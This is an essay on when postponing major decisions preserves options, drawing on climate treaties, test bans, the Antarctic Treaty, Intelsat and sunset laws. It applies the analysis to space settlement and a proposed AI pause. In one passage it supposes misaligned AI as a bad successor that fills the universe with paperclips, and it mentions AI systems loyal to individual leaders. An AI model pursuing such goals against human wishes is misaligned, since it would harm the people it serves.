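In November 1989, ministers from about seventy countries met at Noordwijk in the Netherlands to discuss global warming. Many wanted to freeze carbon dioxide emissions at current levels by 2000 and cut them by 20 per cent by 2005. UPI (1989) reported that the United States, Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union refused. The White House (1989) announced that it had agreed to stabilise emissions "as soon as possible" and to investigate targets. A year later, ministers in Geneva again set no target or date, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Global-Warming Conference Sets No Goals on Gases*.

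The United States wanted a general treaty first and limits later. *Framework Agreement on Climate Change* attributes its opposition to targets and timetables largely to forecasts of the economic cost. The UN climate convention of 1992 therefore contained no binding limits. Rich countries accepted binding limits in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, but the United States never ratified it. Worldwide emissions from fossil fuels were supposed to fall by a fifth by 2005, but they rose by about 30 per cent.

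A simple formula gives the price of the delay. If emissions start at E and fall by the same proportion r every year, they add up to E ÷ r over all future years. To stay within a total of B, the world must therefore cut emissions each year by

r = E ÷ B.

The Global Carbon Project, which tracks emissions, estimated that from the start of 2026 the world could emit about 1,050 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have an even chance of keeping warming to 2°C. For 1.5°C, the figure was about 170 billion. The world emits about 42 billion tonnes a year. It emitted about 28 billion in 1990 and has emitted about 1,270 billion since then.

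| Warming limit | Yearly cut if started in 1990 | Yearly cut if started in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 1.2% | 4% |
| 1.5°C | 1.9% | 25% |

In 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the world economy, fossil emissions fell by about 5 per cent. The lower limit is therefore out of reach by this route, and the higher one has become more than three times as demanding. But solar panels cost over 95 per cent less than they did in 1990, so each tonne is much cheaper to avoid. Waiting alone did not lower the price. It fell partly because governments in Japan, Germany and China paid people to build and install panels when they were still expensive.

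In *Losing Earth* (2018), Nathaniel Rich presented Noordwijk as the moment when the world nearly solved climate change. Critics replied that he underestimated the opposition to any binding treaty. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining one that set no limits for developing countries, and those countries account for nearly all the growth in emissions since 1990. A target agreed at Noordwijk might have encouraged earlier investment, but governments could also have missed it or withdrawn. In January 2026, the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the 1992 convention, which the first President Bush had helped to create (National Security Archive, 2026).

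### Windows that partly reopened

A ban on nuclear tests got a second chance. In 1958 experts from both sides of the Cold War agreed that 170 monitoring posts could detect most underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then stopped testing while they negotiated. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how the talks stalled over inspections. New American data suggested, wrongly, that underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The Americans first asked for about twenty inspections a year, and President Kennedy was eventually willing to consider five. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept no more than three. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was.

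The Soviets resumed testing in September 1961, and the two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons by the end of 1962. The treaty they signed in 1963 banned tests everywhere except underground, which removed the need for inspectors, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. It stopped the superpowers from spreading fallout through the air, but underground testing became routine. More than two-thirds of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests took place after the treaty.

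Detection improved in the meantime. By 1984, two American geophysicists were arguing that on-site inspections were no longer needed, according to Science for Peace. The UN adopted a complete ban in 1996. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that 179 countries have ratified it, but it is still not in force because all 44 countries on a fixed list, including the United States and China, must ratify it first. Most nuclear powers have nevertheless stopped testing, and only North Korea is known to have set off a nuclear explosion since 1998. This may not last, since the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, according to Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

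Negotiators also returned to MIRVs, and in 1993 the United States and Russia signed START II, which would have banned them on land-based missiles. Russia now accepted inspectors, which removed the main obstacle of 1970, but it tied the agreement to an older treaty limiting missile defences and abandoned START II in 2002 when the United States left that treaty. The United States later reduced its land-based missiles to one warhead each anyway, while Russia kept several on many of its own. Total numbers did come down. Norris and Cochran's 1997 edition shows Soviet and then Russian strategic warheads falling from about 11,500 in 1989 to about 7,250 in 1996. These cuts required the end of the Cold War, which nobody in 1972 could have planned on.

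### Delays that led to better decisions

The American model for a climate treaty came from a postponement that had worked. In March 1985, countries signed a convention on protecting the ozone layer that set no limits on the chemicals damaging it, because they could not agree on any. One group wanted to ban those chemicals in spray cans, and the European Community wanted to cap production capacity. The countries agreed to keep negotiating and aim for a protocol by 1987. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required countries to halve their use of the main chemicals, and later amendments phased them out. These requirements were much stronger than anything on offer in 1985. It helped that only a few companies made the chemicals and that they could develop substitutes.

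In September 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a government reviewer, delayed approval by repeatedly asking for better evidence that it was safe. In November 1961 the West German manufacturer withdrew the drug because it caused severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but only about 17 in the United States, where doctors had handed out trial samples. Kelsey could still have approved the drug later if the evidence had been good, so by waiting she risked only that patients would get another sedative a little later.

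### The postponements nobody remembers

These cases show how a delay can close off an option, but we can't use them to estimate how often this happens, because harmless delays get less attention. Historians write about the Baruch Plan because a nuclear arms race followed, but few people write about a treaty that ministers put off for three years and then signed on much the same terms.

Suppose that governments postpone 1,000 large decisions, and that in 50 cases the delay destroys an important option. Historians write about half of those cases and about one in fifty of the others. Readers will then find 25 disasters and 19 harmless delays, and may conclude that postponement goes wrong 57 per cent of the time when the true figure is 5 per cent. Readers can also underestimate how often delay does harm. If a grievance never reached the agenda, there may be no record that anyone had a chance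 to act on it. It is also much harder to identify patients who died because a reviewer held up a useful drug than to count the children whom thalidomide harmed.

Knowing the outcome also changes how people read the documents. Teaching American History's *Compromising on the Slave Trade* warns against interpreting the debates of 1787 in light of the Civil War. Chief Justice Roger Taney held in 1857 that the Constitution protected slavery indefinitely, while Abraham Lincoln argued that the framers had meant slavery to die out eventually. A fairer estimate of the risk would need a list of postponements drawn up before anyone knew how they turned out, such as every treaty proposal that the UN deferred in a given year. Until someone compiles one, a planner can use the famous cases to look for causes of failure, but not to estimate its probability.

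### Warning signs that recur

Wilson's question to the southern delegates works well as a general test. If someone says a problem will soon solve itself, we can ask them to accept a rule that applies only if it doesn't. States that expected to stop importing slaves by 1800 would have lost little by letting Congress forbid it from then on. People who make a confident forecast but refuse to be bound by it may not believe it, or may expect to be in a stronger position later. The slaveholding states did gain votes while they waited, much as seabed mining companies have advanced while countries write the rules.

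Leaders also tend to overestimate how long an advantage will last. Groves expected the American nuclear monopoly to continue for at least ten years, but it lasted four from the first test in 1945. Kissinger told senators in 1972 that the United States would keep its lead in warheads for the five years that SALT I covered. He was right, but by 1981 Soviet missiles carried more warheads than American ones. Anyone who postpones a deal because they are ahead should therefore estimate how strong the other side will be when the current agreement expires and well after that.

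Countries may lose the ability to check an agreement while they can still sign one. In 1972, Nixon and Brezhnev could still have promised not to put several warheads on a missile, but the Americans had already finished the tests that satellites could see. For the test ban, waiting made checking easier because seismologists kept improving their instruments. A negotiator can ask technical staff whether checking is getting easier or harder. If inspectors will soon be unable to tell whether a country is complying, signing a narrow agreement now may be better than waiting for a broad one.

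It is also a bad sign if nobody will say when the question will be reconsidered. "As soon as possible" set no deadline for the United States at Noordwijk, and neither did "all deliberate speed" for southern school districts. The ozone negotiators had a target date and met it. But even a firm date reopens only the question it was set for. Congress ended the import of enslaved people on the first day it could, but slavery remained legal for another 57 years.

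## Sort decisions by whether the delay can be undone

The countries that put off limiting ozone-damaging chemicals in 1985 could still agree on strict limits two years later, although companies had kept making the chemicals in the meantime. This illustrates the main reply to the objection that waiting is also a choice, which is that some delays leave the option open even though every delay has a downside.

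To sort decisions properly, we need to ask whether people could undo the delay as well as whether they could undo the act. People who argue for caution usually consider only the act. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017), an article about strategy for social movements, gives the example of a white cloth. Anyone can dye it black at any time, but making it white again takes much more work, so someone who is unsure should leave it white. The example assumes that nobody else will buy the cloth in the meantime.

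| | People can undo the delay | People cannot undo the delay |
|---|---|---|
| People can undo the act | Do either, and correct it later (a council choosing which evening to meet) | Act (Pye giving its neighbours written permission to graze) |
| People cannot undo the act | Wait (a reviewer considering thalidomide) | Estimate both losses and compare them (a town whose rival may dam the river first) |

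Pye could not get its fields back, although it could have withdrawn its permission later. Frances Kelsey could have approved thalidomide a year later, but nobody could have reversed the birth defects the drug caused.

*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* (MichaelA, 2023) points out that delaying can be better than acting now only if people will know more later or if the act itself will do more good then.

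### Matters of degree

Few decisions fit neatly into one cell. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* defines reversibility as the inverse of the direct cost of going back. For a national park that someone has built on, the direct cost is that of demolishing the buildings, replanting the trees and bringing back the animals. It excludes the taxes the displaced businesses would have paid, because those are a cost of having a park, not of returning to one. On this definition, a decision that would cost £10 million to reverse is ten times as reversible as one that would cost £100 million.

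Some effects also fade without anyone acting to reverse them. MichaelA gives the example of campaigners who draw politicians' attention to an issue and later regret it. If the campaigners stop, politicians may turn to other issues. Even if they don't, they might have noticed the issue by then without the campaign, so the campaign's effect still shrinks.

A decision can move to a different category when how much of its cost can be recovered changes. In Pindyck's pollution example, waiting ten years was $87 million better than adopting a $2 billion policy at once, because the government could never get its money back. Pindyck then lets the government cancel the policy after ten years and recover part of the cost. If the pollutant turns out to be fairly harmless, cancelling would still allow $1.25 billion of further damage, so the government would cancel only if it got back more than that. On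 the same figures, adopting the policy at once becomes the better choice if the government can recover more than about three-quarters of the cost.

### A test for reversible delay

We can test whether a delay is reversible by asking whether the same people could make the same choice at a similar price after a stated wait.

For a wait of centuries, "the same people" has to mean the same groups with roughly the same say. Whether they will still be deciding depends on how likely they are to survive, who else could take the step alone, and whether anyone is gaining enough power to ignore the rest. Whether they will have the same choice depends on how quickly the thing they are deciding about is disappearing, who will hold it in the meantime, and whether inspectors will still be able to check an agreement about it. The price includes the cost of switching from interim rules, compensating people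 who relied on them, and removing anyone in possession. People should agree beforehand on what counts as a similar price, such as one within a tenth of today's. Otherwise, whoever gained from the wait can later describe a large increase as a small one.

A delay that would probably last ten years can be very unlikely to last ten thousand, even if nothing else changes. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* observes that a movement will almost certainly take a hard-to-reverse step eventually if it has repeated opportunities and the chance of taking the step never falls below some minimum. The same reasoning applies to a ban on leaving the solar system. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that somebody breaks the ban, it has a 99 per cent chance of lasting ten years, a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting ten thousand.

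### Galaxies, the solar system and superintelligence

Settling other galaxies is the easiest of the three decisions to classify. Waiting a million years would put only about 0.02 per cent of them out of reach, so people could still make almost the same choice on nearly the same terms. But nobody could call back a fleet that had travelled for centuries at close to the speed of light. Anthony DiGiovanni, quoted in *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, adds that the distances between settlements could make it much harder for them to coordinate afterwards. People should therefore wait, provided nobody else goes.

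Dividing the solar system's resources is harder to sort. The Sun and planets will be much the same in a century, but during a delay countries or companies may occupy the best sites. Moving an occupant becomes more expensive as it builds more there, and it may become strong enough to refuse to bargain. The delay may therefore fail the test on both people and price. A division made today would also be hard to undo, because owners would have to give up their shares. Taken as a single decision, this one belongs in the cell where people have to estimate and compare.

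A failed launch of superintelligence could kill everyone, but people will die during any delay, and a rival may launch first. Bostrom compares the decision to one facing a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient must weigh the danger of surgery against the danger of the disease, and consider whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available.

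New facts could make this delay much easier to reverse, at least for people alive today. Suppose doctors became confident that they could cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, without superintelligence. Bostrom estimates that a 50-year wait would then carry about the same risk of death as a wait of less than ten years does now, so most people could expect to live through it.

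### Splitting a decision

These decisions look easier once we divide them into parts. Whoever is responsible can check whether a delay to each part could be undone, settle the parts that cannot wait and leave the others open.

| Decision | Settle now | Leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Settling other galaxies | Whether anyone may go without wide approval | Whether to go at all, and what to do there |
| Dividing the solar system | Whether occupying a site gives a claim to own it | Who gets what share, and for what purpose |
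| Launching superintelligence | Who may authorise a launch, and what safety evidence they need | When to launch |

Shares belong in the middle column instead if two powers are about to learn which of them will dominate.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue against working only on making superintelligence safe and leaving every other problem for it to solve. They agree that some work can wait. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery enormously, there is little point in spending much more on searching for drugs by hand. But someone might use less advanced AI to seize a country before superintelligence arrives, and would then control the superintelligence that everyone else was counting on for help.

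Other work takes too long to put off until it is needed. Governments can spend years negotiating a treaty, and superintelligence might not speed this up much. Political terms usually last years too, so the people in charge during an intelligence explosion may have taken office well before it began. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and these norms could affect how many drones they build later. They suggest an agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system, at least for now or without widespread approval. This would give people time to decide, with help from superintelligence, how to govern settlement.

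Keeping options open can therefore require a lot of action. In an essay on viatopia for Forethought, MacAskill compares a society that does not know its destination to a teenager who has little idea what to do in life. A good education will keep the teenager's options open, but somebody has to provide it and the teenager has to attend.

MichaelA suggests first piloting a risky action at a smaller scale, which is easier to reverse and shows how good, harmful or reversible the full version would be. A city could try a new voting system for one election. A probe that can copy itself would make a poor pilot, because the people who launched it might be unable to stop it from making more.

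Splitting a decision works badly when one part largely determines another. For example, agreeing to let an impatient person authorise a launch could also decide its date.

### MacAskill's list

MacAskill wants to delay events that could force civilisation onto one path, and lists them in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025).

The first item is the rise or dominance of autocracy after AGI. MacAskill worries that AI systems could be loyal to individual leaders instead of institutions. Even a democracy might become autocratic once it no longer needed people to work or fight. He would like several companies to supply military AI and more than one branch of government to oversee it.

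MacAskill would also delay widespread mining and settlement in space, both to stop anyone from making a brief technological lead permanent and because almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie beyond the solar system. Restrictions could wait until they were needed, for example when the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. New laws could also allow travel outside the solar system only with international agreement, or only for verified scientific purposes. He thinks there might be little opposition to such a clause now.

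Where nobody yet knows enough to make a lasting decision, he wants new laws and global institutions to expire unless people renew them. His examples include the rights of AI systems and the use of space resources.

Finally, he would slow the intelligence explosion, which might delay many other decisions at once. He expects leaders in both the United States and China to want this if the change is very rapid, since an economy that doubled every six months could threaten their positions. But each country would be tempted to speed up secretly, and a limit on software progress would be hard to enforce.

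MacAskill warns that he has not examined these ideas deeply and expects many to prove misguided or even harmful. Some conflict. For example, one way to slow AI is to give a single country a large enough lead that it can pause, but this makes it easier for that country to dominate the others. He therefore prefers a lead held by a coalition of democracies, or by a country where power is spread among several companies. He also thinks the world will probably not delay the race for space resources, so he recommends working on how to divide them fairly as well.

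### If later deciders choose badly

Keeping an option open is useful only if whoever inherits it uses it well. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* collects several versions of this objection, including Gloor's point that careful altruists are unlikely to control the worst futures. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argue that most of the expected harm comes from futures run by indifferent or malicious agents, such as misaligned AI, who would make worse decisions than people could today. One commenter gives the example of machines that reflect at length on whether paperclips should be green or blue before filling the universe with them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that good successors would probably settle space fairly well even if they did choose to go.

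We can include this in the break-even rule for the dam by treating a bad successor as a lost option. Suppose a corrupt council might take over while the geologists are at work, and would build a dam that lost the town £60 million whatever the rock was like. Waiting for a perfect report is better than building now only if the chance of a corrupt council is below 27 per cent.

The objection is a weak reason to decide about space today. A malicious government could settle other galaxies even if its predecessors had already decided the question, so deciding early helps only if the decision binds later governments. People who expect bad successors therefore have more reason to want restrictions that are hard to repeal than to want early settlement.

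But such restrictions would bind good successors too. Eckerström Liedholm describes the same conflict in *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions*. If later people have worse values, we may not want them to reverse what we do, but if they understand nature better, we may want to let them. Given how often people have been wrong about morality, it seems safest to make only a few restrictions permanent, such as a ban on deliberately creating beings to suffer. Gloor also accepts that later people will know more about the world and may find considerations that change which futures seem dangerous.

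### When people disagree about the cell

Critics can also object that the value of waiting varies too much between cases for a four-cell table to be much use. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives climate policy as an example. Waiting can be best if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but acting early is better if they learn slowly and may soon pass a tipping point. The paper reports that studies using realistic figures typically favour a carbon tax soon, though Kolstad's earlier model favoured weaker controls at first. The table cannot settle disputes like this one, but people can use it to see that both losses need an estimate, and to skip the estimates when only one loss is permanent.

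A more serious objection is that people can disagree about whether a decision is deferrable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have called for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom says they want a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. They think launching it soon would almost certainly kill everyone, so to them the case for waiting is clear. Bostrom's models count the deaths of people alive today as permanent losses from delay, which puts the decision in the cell where people have to compare acting with waiting. Haggstrom regards Bostrom's paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position Haggstrom finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

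Safety research might help to settle the part of this dispute about how dangerous a launch would be, but it can't settle whether people not yet born should count. Deciding today also requires a judgement about what the delay would destroy. Anyone who calls a delay reversible should therefore publish how long it will last, who they expect to decide at the end of it and what they expect to be lost in the meantime. A critic can then dispute a particular answer, such as the claim that no rival could launch within five years.

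## Design a postponement that keeps options open

People who decide to wait can still choose how to wait. Governments have tried freezing claims, signing interim agreements and writing laws that expire, and MacAskill has proposed pausing for a month at a time. Each can prevent some, but not all, of the losses that delay causes.

### Freezing claims in Antarctica

By the 1950s, Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway all claimed parts of Antarctica. Arctic Portal's *International Agreements* explains that some of the claims overlap, that other countries recognise none of them, and that the United States and Russia maintain a basis for claims of their own. A weather station could count as evidence of occupation, so each country had a reason to build more.

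Twelve governments stopped this contest in Antarctica with *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), published by the United Nations, without deciding who owned the territory. Under Article IV, no country gives up a claim by signing or has to recognise another country's claim. The governments also agreed in advance on what is in effect a critical date for the whole continent. While the treaty is in force, nothing a country does in Antarctica can support or weaken a claim, and no country may make a new claim or enlarge an existing one.

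The Antarctic Treaty makes its freeze on territorial claims easy to check. Any country with a vote can send observers to any station at any time, or fly over it. The treaty bans military bases and weapons tests, and scientists must share their plans and results as far as practicable, so everyone learns while the decision is postponed. A country that joins later gets a vote only while it does substantial research there, which excludes countries too poor to send an expedition.

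The freeze has worked well. Britain and Argentina, whose Antarctic claims overlap, fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982 but did not fight in Antarctica. Still, governments have prepared for the freeze to end. In late 1977 Argentina flew a pregnant woman to its Esperanza base, where in January 1978 she gave birth to the first person known to have been born on the Antarctic mainland. This suggests that Argentina thought its presence might matter one day. Governments also gave up little by agreeing to the freeze, because nobody in 1959 knew of anything in Antarctica worth the expense of extracting.

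### How a mining agreement became a mining ban

Negotiators left minerals out of the 1959 Antarctic Treaty because they thought it premature to discuss them, according to *Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*. Prospecting companies began asking about minerals around 1970. In 1977 the governments urged everyone to hold off while they worked towards rules. Geologists continued research that sometimes looked almost exactly like prospecting, but they had to announce it beforehand and publish their findings so that no company could gain a secret advantage.

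In June 1988, after six years of negotiation, the governments finished a convention that would have allowed mining in Antarctica under strict conditions. It could take effect only if every country with a claim there joined. Australia and France decided not to join, as the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* (2016) describes, and no country ever ratified the convention. The governments instead signed the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991), which took effect in 1998 and prohibits all mineral activity except research.

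From 2048, any country with a vote can demand a conference to review this ban. The ban does not expire that year, although many people believe it does. Until then, changing it requires the agreement of all the voting countries. A conference could lift the ban only by adopting binding rules on mining at the same time, and all 26 countries that had votes in 1991 would have to ratify the change. If a change adopted by the conference was still not in force three years later, any country could give notice and leave two years after that, so the earliest exit by this route is 2053.

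This postponement kept the option of mining open in one sense, because the minerals are still in the ground. But in 1977 the governments asked companies to wait until there were rules, and now any one of 26 countries can make them go on waiting. People who think mining would ruin Antarctica will be glad that the wait can be extended this way.

The commission that manages Antarctic fisheries also decides by consensus, but fishing is allowed unless its members agree to restrict it. A single country can therefore preserve the right to fish, just as it can preserve the ban on mining on land. *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* (Heath, 2026) reports that the commission failed to agree on a new protected area for the tenth year in a row. In 2024, a rule that spread the krill catch over several areas lapsed because members could not agree to renew it. The next season,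 boats reached the overall catch limit for the first time and the fishery closed early.

### Interim terms with a date for renegotiation

Intelsat, an international organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites, began with an agreement that its members knew was temporary. The United States and a small group of allies signed it in 1964, two years after Congress authorised the project, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States was far ahead in the technology and got 60.1 per cent of the votes. The most important decisions required another 12.5 per cent, so the United States needed some European support. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days, which Canada, Australia and Japan could supply between them.

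In return, the United States promised to negotiate permanent terms later, when everyone expected its lead to be smaller. Those talks opened in 1969, and the new terms took effect in 1973, roughly when the United States had said it would give up control. The new terms limited it to 40 per cent of the votes and took management of the system away from the American company that had run it.

The original terms stayed in force during the talks, so customers kept their service. The 1964 agreement also required any permanent agreement to protect members' investments, so members had less to fear from a change. But they could not renegotiate the type of satellite, and choosing it was the main reason American officials had wanted early control. The officials chose a system that could serve poor countries as well as rich ones, over one that the telephone company AT&T would probably have built for rich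 countries only. By 1969 the chosen system already covered every inhabited continent.

Intelsat's arrangement may be harder to repeat with AGI. Forethought notes that the United States might be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control if its lead were growing. Its allies would also have less reason to believe its promise to give up that influence, since they would be less able to enforce it. MacAskill still draws heavily on Intelsat in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, where he tries to avoid locking in major decisions.

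### Laws that expire

In 1264 the University of Oxford turned against a man called Henry Symeonis, and for centuries its graduates had to swear never to be reconciled with him. Oxford dropped the oath in 1827. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) gives this as an example of a rule that remained after everyone had forgotten the reason for it.

A *sunset clause* prevents this by ending a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years, because he calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive when it passed would be dead by then. MacAskill suggests 20 years for major new laws and institutions. Forethought says a law could instead expire once computers have done a certain amount of work, since a lot might happen in a few years of very fast technological change.

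Expiry dates are common in US law. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) finds that an overwhelming portion of the laws passed by Congress are temporary. In 1976, Colorado passed the first state law requiring agencies to justify their existence or close. By 1982, 35 states had such laws, according to Common Cause's *The Status of Sunset in the States*. Agencies usually face review every 4 to 12 years (Baugus and Bose, *Sunset Legislation in the States*, 2015). But legislatures have closed few of them, and some states have repealed the review requirement (Ballotpedia, *Sunset provision*).

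The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, shows how temporary powers can last. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept extending the other two until they lapsed in 2020. We can't judge from one law how often this happens, but it shows that a powerful agency may be able to use an expiry date as a chance to win permanent authority.

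Ryan Quandt and a co-author compared American states from 1963 to 2022 in a study summarised by the Cicero Institute's *New Research*. They found the most consistent gains when the law put whole agencies at risk of closure, though the results varied a good deal between states. Expiry dates on individual rules helped only when legislators seriously reviewed the rule and had to act to keep it. Otherwise, the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* concludes, they become "symbolic deadlines". The study was about efficient government, so it gives only indirect evidence about whether expiry dates keep options open. Expiry dates probably work better against forgotten rules than against rules with powerful supporters. They can also do harm when the expiring rule protects the option, as with the krill.

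### One month at a time

MacAskill suggests starting with a pause short enough that a government might agree to it. As an intelligence explosion began, the country leading in AI could stop work on the most advanced systems for one month. Its leaders could then extend the pause by a month, and later by several more. The country might manage this alone without losing its lead, and its leaders would choose each extension with better information and better AI advice than anyone has today. He would use the same method for a world constitution. Delegates would have a month to write one, and if that was too short, they could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then negotiate again.

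One commenter, OscarD, supports the idea but warns that people who want AI to advance quickly may see a one-month pause as the first step towards a permanent ban, especially if its supporters openly say that it might be extended. OscarD doesn't want supporters to hide that possibility. They could instead offer to limit the pause's total length or require a larger majority for each extension, though either might end the pause too soon.

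Another commenter, Jacob Watts, doubts that short pauses would naturally lead to longer ones. A ruler trying to entrench power wants the same thing throughout, so each success helps with the next, but people who are reflecting may change their minds, including about whether to continue. Watts also pointed out that a series of provisional constitutions could end in lock-in.

Suppose each vote to extend a pause has a four-in-five chance of passing. If leaders vote every month, the pause lasts five months on average and has a 9 per cent chance of lasting a year. If the first term is still one month but each extension is twice as long as the previous term, three extensions take the pause past a year, and the chance of it lasting that long rises to 51 per cent. Longer extensions make a pause more durable, but they give leaders fewer chances to end one that is going badly.

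### The case against waiting for centuries

The strongest objections to a long reflection apply even if people design it carefully. Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that humanity could make itself safe without first making momentous, irreversible decisions. Removing the main risks of extinction would probably require very different political institutions, perhaps a world government or a single dominant power. Setting up such institutions would itself be one of the largest choices that the reflection was meant to postpone. To keep everyone waiting afterwards, the institutions would have to stop people from pursuing their own interests, which could make the institutions authoritarian. Stocker also doubts that people can solve moral philosophy in isolation from ordinary life, or that there is a single best future for them to discover. He also asks why people who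 could spend 10,000 years on philosophy together would ever want to stop.

The economist Robin Hanson observes that irreversible change is common. Millions of people make small choices that push in the same direction, and within a few decades the result is so widespread that it is extremely hard to reverse. Nobody decided, for example, that most people should live in cities, but it would be nearly impossible to send them back to farms. An authority trying to prevent this sort of change for centuries would have to control far more of daily life than one trying to prevent a nuclear war. Hanson thinks such an authority could fairly be called a world government.

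He adds that the wait would change the people waiting. After generations in a society that avoided change, many would come to see avoiding change as the right way to live. If ending the wait required a strong consensus, a small group that liked things as they were could block it, and the reflection might go on forever.

Other critics worry that such a society would also reason worse. A company that misunderstands its customers loses money, and an army that misunderstands its enemy loses battles. These pressures are often cruel, but they punish some kinds of error. Without them, ideas might spread because they are flattering or because people are afraid to disagree. If the economy stopped growing, people could get richer only at one another's expense, and many would put their effort into arguing that they morally deserved a larger share. Careful thinkers might also lose a skill they now exercise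 on practical problems.

### How far a narrower postponement answers the critics

Supporters of a long reflection can reply that people need to postpone only a few decisions. Ord would put off radical steps, such as genetically altering human biology, while ordinary life continued.

This reply weakens Stocker's objection to a treaty on settling space, but the objection still has force against Ord's plan of reaching existential security first. Twelve governments froze claims to Antarctica without creating a world government, and a larger group might do the same for other star systems. Existential security is much harder to reach because it would mean, among other things, that nobody anywhere could release an engineered plague. A narrow postponement can start before humanity is secure, though people must accept the background risk while it lasts.

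The reply also doesn't require anyone to stop the gradual changes Hanson describes. But supporters can't expect later people to choose from the same position as people today, because cities, loyalties and values will have changed by then. Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. The remaining dispute is mostly about long periods. Only a few governments and companies can launch a spacecraft out of the solar system today, so enforcing a ban would not require watching many people. If thousands of groups can do it 300 years from now, enforcement might require something close to the authority Hanson fears.

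The reply does little to address his worry about vetoes, of which the Antarctic mining ban is a mild example. A postponement that ends unless people renew it avoids this problem, but a small group can block the renewal. Since no voting rule prevents both, people should consider whether ending too late or too early would be easier to correct. It makes sense for a ban on sending fleets to distant galaxies to continue during a disagreement, because waiting another century would lose almost nothing and nobody could recall a fleet. It would be safer for a provisional world government's powers to lapse if people disagreed about renewing them.

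Stagnation is less of a worry if the postponement is narrow, because science, trade and competition could continue, at least for a time. If humanity's energy use grew by 2 per cent a year from about 20 trillion watts today, after about 460 years it would equal all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and after about 1,500 years it would equal the Sun's entire output. A ban on using resources in space could therefore hold back growth within a few centuries, while a ban on leaving the solar system need not do so for over a thousand years. A 10,000-year period of reflection would be long enough for either ban to hold back growth.

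### A checklist for a sound deferral

Anyone proposing a postponement should be able to answer six questions before it starts. The table gives the answers for two past postponements and for MacAskill's proposed pause.

| | Antarctic mining | Intelsat | A one-month AI pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do people hold back from? | All mineral activity except research | Fixing permanent votes and management | Developing more advanced AI |
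| Who enforces it? | Each government, with inspections by the others | The members, who held the United States to its promise of new talks | The leading country |
| What do they learn meanwhile? | The geology and the environmental risks | How to run a global satellite system | How long a pause they need |
| Who gets compensation? | Nobody | Nobody, but permanent terms had to protect investments | Not settled |
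| When does it end? | No end date; a review is possible from 2048 | When permanent terms took effect, after talks due within about five years | After a month, unless leaders extend it |
| What if they cannot agree by then? | The ban continues | The interim terms continue | Development resumes |

Compensation is the weakest row in the table. Countries agreed to hold off mining in Antarctica without it, but only because mining there was not yet worth much. A company that had to stop training an AI system would lose far more, and might spend heavily to defeat the pause. Governments could agree beforehand to cover part of the company's losses, which would also make them less likely to extend a pause carelessly.

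The last question deserves the most attention because it affects how people bargain long before the deadline. Suppose two countries share a lunar base that earns £10 million a year. Under their interim terms, the country that built it gets £8 million and its partner gets £2 million. A permanent agreement would let them expand and earn £12 million. If the interim terms continue during a deadlock, the builder can hold out for its 8 plus half of the extra 2, which leaves its partner with 3. If the terms change to an equal split at the deadline, each country can count on 5 without a deal, and sharing the extra 2 equally gives each 6. The partner should ask for this clause at the start, while the builder still needs its help.

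A deadline may also fail because nobody has made clear what happens if it is missed. In 2021 the Pacific island state of Nauru used a clause in the law of the sea that gave the International Seabed Authority two years to finish its rules for deep-sea mining. The deadline passed in July 2023 without any rules, and members disagreed about whether they now had to consider applications to mine. In July 2026 the authority delayed the rules again, as Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports.
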